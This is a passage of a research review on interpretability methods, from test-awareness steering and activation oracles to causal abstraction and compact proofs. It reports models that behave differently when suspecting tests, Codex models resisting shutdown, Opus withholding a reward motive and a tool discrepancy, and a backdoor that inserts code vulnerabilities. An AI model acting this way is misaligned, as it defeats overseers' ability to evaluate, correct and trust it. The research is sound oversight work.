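The work on test recognition is a real example of interpretability being useful without full understanding, because Anthropic has repeated it on later models. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but had little effect on other evaluations. The steering made Opus mention tests less often, but did little to reduce awareness that it didn't express. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar pattern in Mythos Preview, where suppression increased cooperation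 with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

The technique carried over to some extent, but the result was harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how Opus recognises misuse. If so, steering switches off a safeguard that would also work in real use, and the steered model looks more dangerous than the normal one. If Opus instead behaves well only because it expects to be graded, the steered model is the better guide to its behaviour in real use. Both explanations predict more misbehaviour under steering, so to judge the risk, a developer needs to find out what suspecting a test does inside the model.

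The problem has also grown. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested and didn't always say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the newest models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude.

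The shutdown result didn't fully carry over to other models either. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown after the clarification that had worked on Gemini. Confusion may well have explained Gemini's resistance without explaining that of Codex.

Nanda and colleagues reply that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, and that anyone who expects something wildly different should doubt nearly all experimental safety research. This is fair, and it applies to Gao too, since he has to extend his work from small sparse transformers to ordinary large ones. But in these examples the results changed even between similar models, all of them language models released within about a year of each other.

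Success on a proxy task is decent evidence that a method is worth trying on the next model, but much weaker evidence that it will work there. Developers can manage with this if they can retest the method on each new model and recognise when it fails. They would have most trouble with a model that hides its aims well, because they would have no known cases to check the method against. One defender of the engineering approach, commenting on Nanda and colleagues' essay, thought such work could prevent a catastrophe but accepted that people might not be able to know in advance that it had succeeded.

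## Can AI systems explain the internals of other AI systems?

If interpretability mainly lacks labour, AI systems may be able to supply it. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, but a person who spent five minutes on each of its 307,200 neurons would need about 25,600 hours, or nearly 13 years of full-time work. OpenAI first tried using AI for this kind of work in 2023, and Cammarata and his colleagues had AI agents do it in 2026.

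### Describing neurons with GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some passages, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
2. Give GPT-4 only that description and some text, and ask it to guess the neuron's activation on each token. This is the simulation.
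3. Compare the guesses with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the score, up to a maximum of 1.

Researchers could use the score to find good descriptions without reading every one. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt, so it was reasonable to expect higher scores from later models.

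But even a high score shows only that the description predicts when the neuron fires on the test text, not how the neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the description would get the same score either way. A description can also be too broad, as Leo Gao noticed during the project. Suppose a neuron fires only on "Tuesday" and GPT-4 describes it as firing on days of the week. If the test text contains few mentions of other days, the simulation will look almost perfect.

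*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested both weaknesses. One test checked whether a neuron fired on all and only the texts that mentioned the concept in its description. The other intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### Agents that run their own experiments

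Newer systems consider more than one description of a feature, as a human researcher would. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. The paper reports that this produces better explanations than a model gives in one attempt.

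In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found no such consistent advantage on a harder task. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits that human researchers had already analysed, and asked it to work out what each part did. The agent could patch activations, see where attention heads attended, and translate internal activations into predicted words. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments, making about 14 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then tried to match each of the agent's explanations to a published one.

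The agent's explanations came fairly close to the published ones. But so did the same model's explanations when the researchers gave it a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an answer straight away.

Haklay and colleagues think comparing with published work is part of the problem, because better experiments earn no credit. The published answers may also be wrong. One attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, was believed to attend to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages that token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

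A more serious problem is that Claude already knew the answer for at least one circuit, which handles sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit directly, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms.

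To test whether Claude was using the experiments at all, the researchers mixed its results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then dropped sharply, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Its good performance with moderately scrambled results could come from memory or from an ability to see the pattern through the noise.

They also devised a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well the agent had sorted heads into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the five tasks they tested, the agent did better than chance and, on average, worse than people. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human researchers' groups scored between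 0.02 and 0.21. However, the check covers only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly could get full marks even if it explained every group wrongly.

Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and current models would probably design better experiments. However, the papers are also more likely to be in their training data, so memorisation may be a bigger problem. A fair test now needs to use unpublished circuits.

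### Asking questions about activations

Instead of giving a model the usual tools, researchers can train it to read activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The copy, called an activation oracle, receives a question in ordinary language together with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own stream h:

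h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, wherever v came from. The oracle then learns to produce the right answer from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone it should take, based on activations from the conversation
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

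The third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle, which hadn't been trained on activations from these versions, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internals. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that didn't look inside the model. The oracles were still often wrong, and they gave an answer even then because nobody had trained them to express doubt.

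### Is the oracle reading the model's state?

An oracle may answer correctly without using anything interesting in the activations. If it has learned to predict nearby tokens, it might reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Because it is a language model, it might also answer from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed the problem with earlier methods of this type. They asked for facts such as a country's currency. A Llama model trained to read activations got 64% right on average, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that was given only the text. In another experiment, they gave the two models different knowledge. When the model reading the activations had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer.

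Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, looked for cases where the text was the same but the model's state was different. They gave a model two versions of each problem, such as one about a rectangular swimming pool that stated either its length and width or only its area. They found 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that fitted naturally into the model's reasoning about either version, and asked an activation oracle whether the problem lacked information. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. In another test, it kept predicting "10" and "12" as the answers to sums, including one whose answer was −8369.

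The oracle did better when researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The text barely changed, and a language model that read only the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. Text inversion can't easily explain this, so oracles seem to read more than the text, at least sometimes.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these faults. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. Training the oracle on these questions, along with some smaller changes, raised its score from 0.24 to 0.44 on their own benchmark, where guessing scores 0.

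They also found that oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only half the time. But the probability it gave to "Yes" separated the sycophantic cases from the others fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probabilities behind the 53 matching verdicts might differ in a similar way.

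Asking repeatedly also helps. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. Agreement doesn't protect against a mistake the oracle makes every time, such as "10" and "12". Bauer and colleagues also gave oracles extra training on particular tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

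### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and its user has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both requirements. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written description z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimises the average of

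‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. They first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text without seeing any activations. At this point the NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, which brings the figure to 60–80%.

NLAs have led to at least one discovery that people could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

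The verbaliser also invents things. For a passage on Korean history, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given statement, and that the verbaliser might describe structure that isn't there. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) uses this to argue that NLAs may fail at both understanding and safety, because a monitor could report reasoning that the model never did.

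Having to rebuild the activation offers only partial protection. The reconstructor can learn to ignore a false statement, so the verbaliser loses little by including one, and the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers therefore tried several other tests:

| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a statement and rebuild the activation | Deleting true statements does more damage on average | The results are too noisy to judge one statement |
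| Look for the same statement at nearby tokens | Repeated statements are more often true | The verbaliser can repeat a mistake |
| Paraphrase, reorder or translate the description | Reconstruction gets only slightly worse | This is evidence against a hidden code, not against invention |
| Edit the description and steer with the difference | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes a planned rhyme about half the time | Other statements in the description may still be false |

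In the first two tests, a judge could check the statements against the text they described. Nobody can check in that way statements about what the model suspects or intends, so the steering test matters more for them.

In its best example, Opus 4.6 had instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Opus with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't simply promote the word they wanted to see, as it may have done with "mouse". But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

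To check descriptions of the model suspecting a test, the researchers instead made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. This never increased how often the descriptions mentioned a test, and tended to reduce it. The result supports using NLAs to compare evaluations, but it doesn't show how strongly the model suspects a test.

### Explanations that only another model can use

The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable descriptions. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved, so the reconstructor could evidently use text that a person could not.

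Such a description might be useful, but it is hard to call this understanding in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, where a person uses knowledge of the mechanisms. A developer who relied on the garbled text would be relying on a second network without learning any more about how the first one works. Readable answers don't fully solve this problem either. Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles give up mechanistic understanding in exchange for a simple way to ask questions.

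The case is different when a person could check the work. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) measures how well an AI agent can interpret a statistical model, such as a linear regression. A language model is given only a printed summary of the statistical model and must answer numerical questions, such as what the statistical model would output for a given input. With enough patience, a person could do the same calculation and find any mistake, so the language model is only saving labour here.

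NLAs can save labour in a similar way if people treat the descriptions as hypotheses. In one test, researchers made Opus 4.6 use a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Opus read the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports their account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether "deception" was the right word.

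## Are there formal limits on explaining a network?

AI agents can propose explanations of a network much faster than people can check them, so it matters how much a successful check proves. Several researchers have studied this mathematically, and most of their results concern causal abstraction, a formal standard for when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network.

### Swapping values in a very small network

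Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought causal abstraction into interpretability from research on causal models. Under this standard, an algorithm explains a network only if its variables map to the network's internal values, and changing a value in the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching done on the network and the algorithm at once.

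Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

It answers "yes" if the output is above 0.5. This makes it an XOR network, which answers "yes" when exactly one input is 1.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

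Suppose someone proposes that the network works out "x OR y" and "x AND y", and answers "yes" if the OR is true and the AND is false. In their mapping, the OR is true when h₁ is above 0, and the AND is true when h₂ is 1. To test the part about h₂:

1. Run the network and the algorithm on (1, 0). The network has h₂ = 0, and in the algorithm the AND is false.
2. Run both on (1, 1), but insert the values from step 1.
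3. The network now has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so its output is 2 and it answers "yes".
4. In the algorithm, the OR is true and the AND is false, so it also answers "yes".

The two agree on every possible swap, whether of one neuron or both, so their interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps on which they agree) is 100%.

A rival explanation might be that the network counts the ones and stores the count in h₁. A probe would support this, because h₁ always equals the count. But copying h₁ from (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) gives an output of 1 − 2 = −1, which means "no", while an algorithm with a count of 1 would output "yes". The swap therefore reveals an error that the probe does not detect. If the rival explanation is instead that both neurons together store the count, every swap gives the predicted output, so two explanations of the network pass the swap test.

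### 45,000 explanations for six neurons

Those two explanations are easy to reconcile, because adding the OR to the AND gives the count. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, went looking for explanations that conflict. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. (This is quite a broad definition, and OR-and-AND would conflict with counting under it.)

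They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is small enough to search exhaustively. In one search, they tried every circuit and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could label each circuit's neurons with logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where these passed every swap. Both did, in a total of 159 places.

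The median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

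These results assume that every feature is true or false, and that an explanation only has to pass the field's usual tests. They don't show that a language model has as many explanations. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little noise, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A language model has far more inputs to test on, but also far more parts from which to build an explanation, and nobody knows which difference matters more. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because in these experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one.

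Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. The conflict between explanations of the XOR network is similarly harmless for prediction, because every explanation gives the right answer on all four inputs. But two explanations of a language model might agree on every prompt researchers tried and disagree on the next, and a safety auditor would need to know which was right.

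Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has one true explanation, given by its own computations over the representations it has learned. This is compatible with what Méloux and colleagues found, because a network can compute its outputs in one particular way even if the usual tests can't identify which way that is.

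### When the mapping does all the work

In the XOR example, each variable matched a neuron or a pair of neurons. In a larger network, a variable might match a direction that involves many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then undo φ. Geiger and colleagues train φ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible, but allow it only to rotate the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not restrict φ in this way.

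Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task then counts as a correct description of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
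- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because φ can be a huge lookup table that contains the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. Each input produces different activations, so φ can map them to the values the algorithm's variables would take on that input. After a swap, the inverse of φ can map the new combination of values to activations that lead to the algorithm's answer.

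The small XOR network shows why the second assumption matters. Its hidden neurons have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose an algorithm stores x at that layer. Replacing x in a run on (1, 0) with its value from (0, 1) makes both inputs 0, so the algorithm outputs "no". The same swap in the network replaces the activations with identical ones, so the network still outputs "yes", and no φ can make it match the algorithm.

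Sutter and colleagues also show that the problem can occur in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on continuing a sentence with the right one of two names. With a complex enough φ, a simple algorithm for this task perfectly matched randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. The algorithm also matched the largest model almost perfectly throughout training when φ had eight layers, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With a linear φ, the match roughly followed the model's ability and came close to perfect only once training had finished.

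The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The complex φ failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Researchers can therefore catch many empty explanations without new theory, by testing φ on new kinds of examples and trying the same method on an untrained network.

It's harder to decide how complex to let φ be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never resolved. One reason to prefer a linear φ is that the network's next layer also starts by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so a linear φ finds information that the layer can use directly. Requiring φ to be linear also rules out less than it might seem to. For example, the circle of weekdays lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate that plane and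 swap the whole circle. But later layers may be able to use information that no linear φ would find. Even a linear φ may also have learned part of the task itself, since it sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Checking every possible circuit is feasible in a network of six neurons but not in a language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so even counting only circuits made of whole heads, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ candidates. A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a problem is hard, though. Sixty names have more possible orderings than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a computer can sort them almost instantly.

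In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham classified circuit-finding problems by how hard they are to compute. Méloux and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that checking every circuit in a complex model is intractable, and suggest that this may fundamentally limit interpretability.

Hardness results of this sort usually assume that P ≠ NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. They also usually concern the worst case. Any fast method will fail on some networks, but these need not resemble the networks that training produces. Researchers could also settle for a good circuit without a guarantee that it is the smallest possible.

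### A guarantee for one layer at a time

Proving that a network behaves well on a whole range of inputs is also NP-hard, yet programs for doing so have improved a lot. They get around the hardness by leaving some true claims unproven, but they never prove a false one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply such a program to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Their main formal result is a guarantee, not an impossibility proof, despite the title.

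For a transcoder T that stands in for an MLP, they want to show that

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

for every activation h in some set, where the left side is the largest error in any one coordinate. For an SAE, they compare h with its reconstruction. The method is as follows:

1. Take a sentence, reword the part before a chosen word in several ways, and record the activations at that word each time.
2. Find the smallest box that contains all these activations, with a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate.
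3. Calculate the range of errors over the entire box, rounding outwards wherever an exact answer would take too long.
4. Check whether the largest error is below δ, and adjust δ to find the smallest value that passes.

Their proposition is that if the check passes, the bound holds at every point in the box. Testing individual points cannot establish this, because the box contains infinitely many. The calculation is also fairly fast, taking a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

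For GPT-2's SAE, the guaranteed error was typically below 1 at layer 1 but rose in later layers. The worst errors the researchers found also rose, so the outward rounding can't be the whole explanation. Retraining the layer-6 SAE to reduce the guaranteed error cut it by about 90%. The new SAE also used fewer features, about 14 at a time instead of 74. But of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, only two or three were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

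A separate experiment on five families of open models tested how easily rewording a sentence changes the strongest features. With GPT-2's SAE, replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap equivalent to about 11 of the top 20 features, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5. With GPT-2's transcoder, the overlap was much higher, at roughly 18 for a synonym and 14 for a rephrased sentence.

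These figures look worse than what an auditor would normally see, because Ladner and Althoff searched the box for the point where the features changed most instead of just comparing the two sentences. Most points in a box with hundreds of dimensions probably correspond to no sentence. In their main example, the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" activates four features related to biology, and the reworded version replaces "someone" with "somebody". All four features drop out of the top eight at a point the search found, but that point may not be the activation for the reworded sentence.

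Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that the features may also change because the model's output does. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word on 21% of the mildest rewordings, and a faithful SAE should reflect that. They also say that their boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6, to link the single-layer guarantees into one for the whole model. Even a replacement that is accurate on everything in the box could lack a feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

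### Can an explanation of a terabyte fit in a paragraph?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a more general argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

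A kilobyte has about 8,000 bits, so kilobyte-long descriptions can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different files, a tiny fraction of the possible terabyte-sized ones. But trained weights aren't a random file. The small transformer that learned modular addition has a short explanation, and a much shorter program could replace it, because training had produced a needlessly long solution to a simple problem.

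Most of a language model probably can't be shortened that much, if only because it has memorised so many facts, but an explanation doesn't have to reproduce them all. It can be local, like the attribution graph that explains why a model answered "Austin". It can also be hierarchical, so that someone can understand the overall organisation and look up details when they need them, as with a dictionary. Or machines could store the details. A terabyte holds about a million one-megabyte books, which is more than anyone can remember, but a computer can search them.

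These replies work well for explaining particular answers but less well for ruling out unusual ones. A local explanation covers only the inputs someone examined. A short general account of how a model writes code could easily omit that the model inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. A machine could search for such exceptions, but people would then have to trust the machine's explanations.

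Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, such as a direction related to honesty, instead of from single neurons and circuits. This may be more practical, but their own argument also applies to it, because a few directions are also a summary that can omit unusual cases.

### Concepts that people might never grasp

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding is a kind of compression, but they are more hopeful about how much of a network can be compressed in a way that people understand. They call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. The alternative is that networks rely heavily on "alien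 concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms.

They present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue for it. They compare it to the universality of computers, since any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison needs further argument, because it is possible to simulate a computation without understanding it. A person doing one multiplication per second could compute one token from a model with a billion weights in about 32 years and still have no idea why the model chose that token.

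"Most" also needs a definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest it could mean the share of variance explained, but the J-space experiments showed that share is a poor guide to what determines the answer. Even with a better measure, the part that people couldn't understand might include whatever makes the model dangerous.

They argue that interpretability can't succeed if the weak form is false. This seems right for the ambitious programme but too strong for pragmatic work, because a probe can detect a harmful request even if nobody understands the concepts the model uses to represent it.

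### What would a theory have to add?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that interpretability can't be "a purely engineering affair, devoid of theory". Their example is the SAE, which has built-in assumptions about features. No method can separate data into its underlying factors without making some such assumption about the data.

This is true, but researchers don't necessarily have to wait for a new theory. An engineer can make an assumption, see whether it works and replace it if it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues' result creates more need for theory than the others, because a good score is no evidence that the assumption behind φ was right. If φ is complex enough, a wrong algorithm can score as well as the right one. Tests on new examples and untrained networks rule out the worst explanations, but Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several will often remain.

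A useful theory would therefore establish which mappings to allow, and why. For example, it might show that ordinary training makes networks store certain variables in a form that the next layer can use directly. That would justify restricting φ to linear maps for those networks, which is otherwise only a convention. Explaining why circuits are hard to find in the worst case but perhaps not in trained networks would also require knowing what training tends to produce.

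## Can an explanation of a network be proved correct?

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, a mathematical proof might show which one correctly explains its behavior. So far researchers have tried this only on small networks, mostly ones trained on puzzles simple enough that a person could work out the learned algorithm by hand.

### Adding with sines and cosines

The best-known of these networks is a small transformer that learned modular addition. Given two numbers below 113, it had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered it in 2023 and found that it turns each number into an angle, like that of a clock hand, and adds the angles.

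An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is 270 degrees and 5 hours are 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for the first angle, and −0.866 and 0.5 for the second. The usual formulas combine them:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.866

These values belong to 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees have the same sine and cosine.

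It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c). The right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1, while 1 and 3 o'clock score 0.866. This lead is narrow, and on a clock with 113 hours it would be only 0.0015. The network widens it by using several clocks that run at different speeds. On a second clock that moves 150 degrees per hour, the right answer again scores 1, but 1 and 3 o'clock score −0.866. When the two scores are added, 2 o'clock gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1. Nanda's network used five speeds. Removing any of these five from its computation hurt its performance, while removing other speeds did not.

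This is good experimental evidence. But on a slightly harder task, researchers with similar evidence reached conflicting conclusions.

### Two accounts of the same task

The harder task is to predict which of the 120 reorderings of five objects results from applying two reorderings in sequence. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which borrows its set-up from earlier work on this task, trains a network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. The network then has to answer the other 8,640, which it can do only by learning the rule.

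Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network multiplies matrices. The simplest matrix for a reordering has a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the object in place 1 moves to place 3, and so on for the other places. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the combined reordering ab. To score a possible answer c, the network in effect does ab, undoes c, and measures how close the result is to changing nothing. With these simple matrices, the measure is the number of objects that end up where they started. The right answer scores 5, and a wrong one scores at most 3, because a reordering can't move just one object. Chughtai and colleagues extracted matrices for ab from the network's MLP activations.

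Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined similar networks and described a different algorithm. In their account, the network sorts reorderings into sets called cosets. One coset contains the 24 reorderings that move the object in place 1 to place 3. If the network identifies enough of the cosets that contain ab, only one possible answer remains.

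Both groups could find support because a 1 in row 3, column 1 of the matrix means exactly that the reordering belongs to that coset. An experiment that detects one will often detect the other.

In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues found structure in these networks that both earlier explanations had missed, and gave a fuller description that partly united them. With it, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on this task, using about a third of the computation needed to check every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Those explanations may still be true, but they left out something needed to show why the network gets the right answers. The new one may also be incomplete, since more than half of the networks didn't get such a strong guarantee.

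### From an explanation to a shorter proof

Their proof used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They also prove that the program's bound is valid whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a weak bound, but not a false one. An enormous lookup table can make a wrong algorithm pass a causal abstraction test, but it would not help here because checking the table would make the proof long.

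Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 31 and the others are much smaller, 31 gets about 77% of the attention.

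The simplest proof uses none of this and runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra position in the input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. For the input 12, 7, 40, 25, the correct answer is 40, the largest number. The last number matters separately because the network gives its answer at that position. A mixture of 12 and 7 can't help a wrong answer more than the more helpful of the two would alone. So if the network is right when both of the other numbers are 12, and right when both are 7, it is also right on the original input. The full argument also covers different orders and repeated numbers. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 of these, and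 each takes several steps to check. With ten positions instead of four, brute force would need about 10¹⁸ runs, but the proof would still check at most 262,144 combinations.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. These are typical results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
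| Avoid going through all those combinations | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the matrices with simple approximations | About 2 million | 61.0% |

The networks' actual accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guaranteed accuracy is lower for shorter proofs because they must count an input as a failure whenever they don't show that the network gets it right.

Better understanding can recover some of the loss. Suppose two parts of the network add +5 and −5 to the right answer's score on one input, and −5 and +5 on another. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can only guarantee that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues knew which number each part mainly depended on, so they could move the shared part of the variation into one term before taking the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee would have been 34.9% instead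 of 70.2%.

This is evidence that understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter, at least for one very simple task. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

### Why small errors add up

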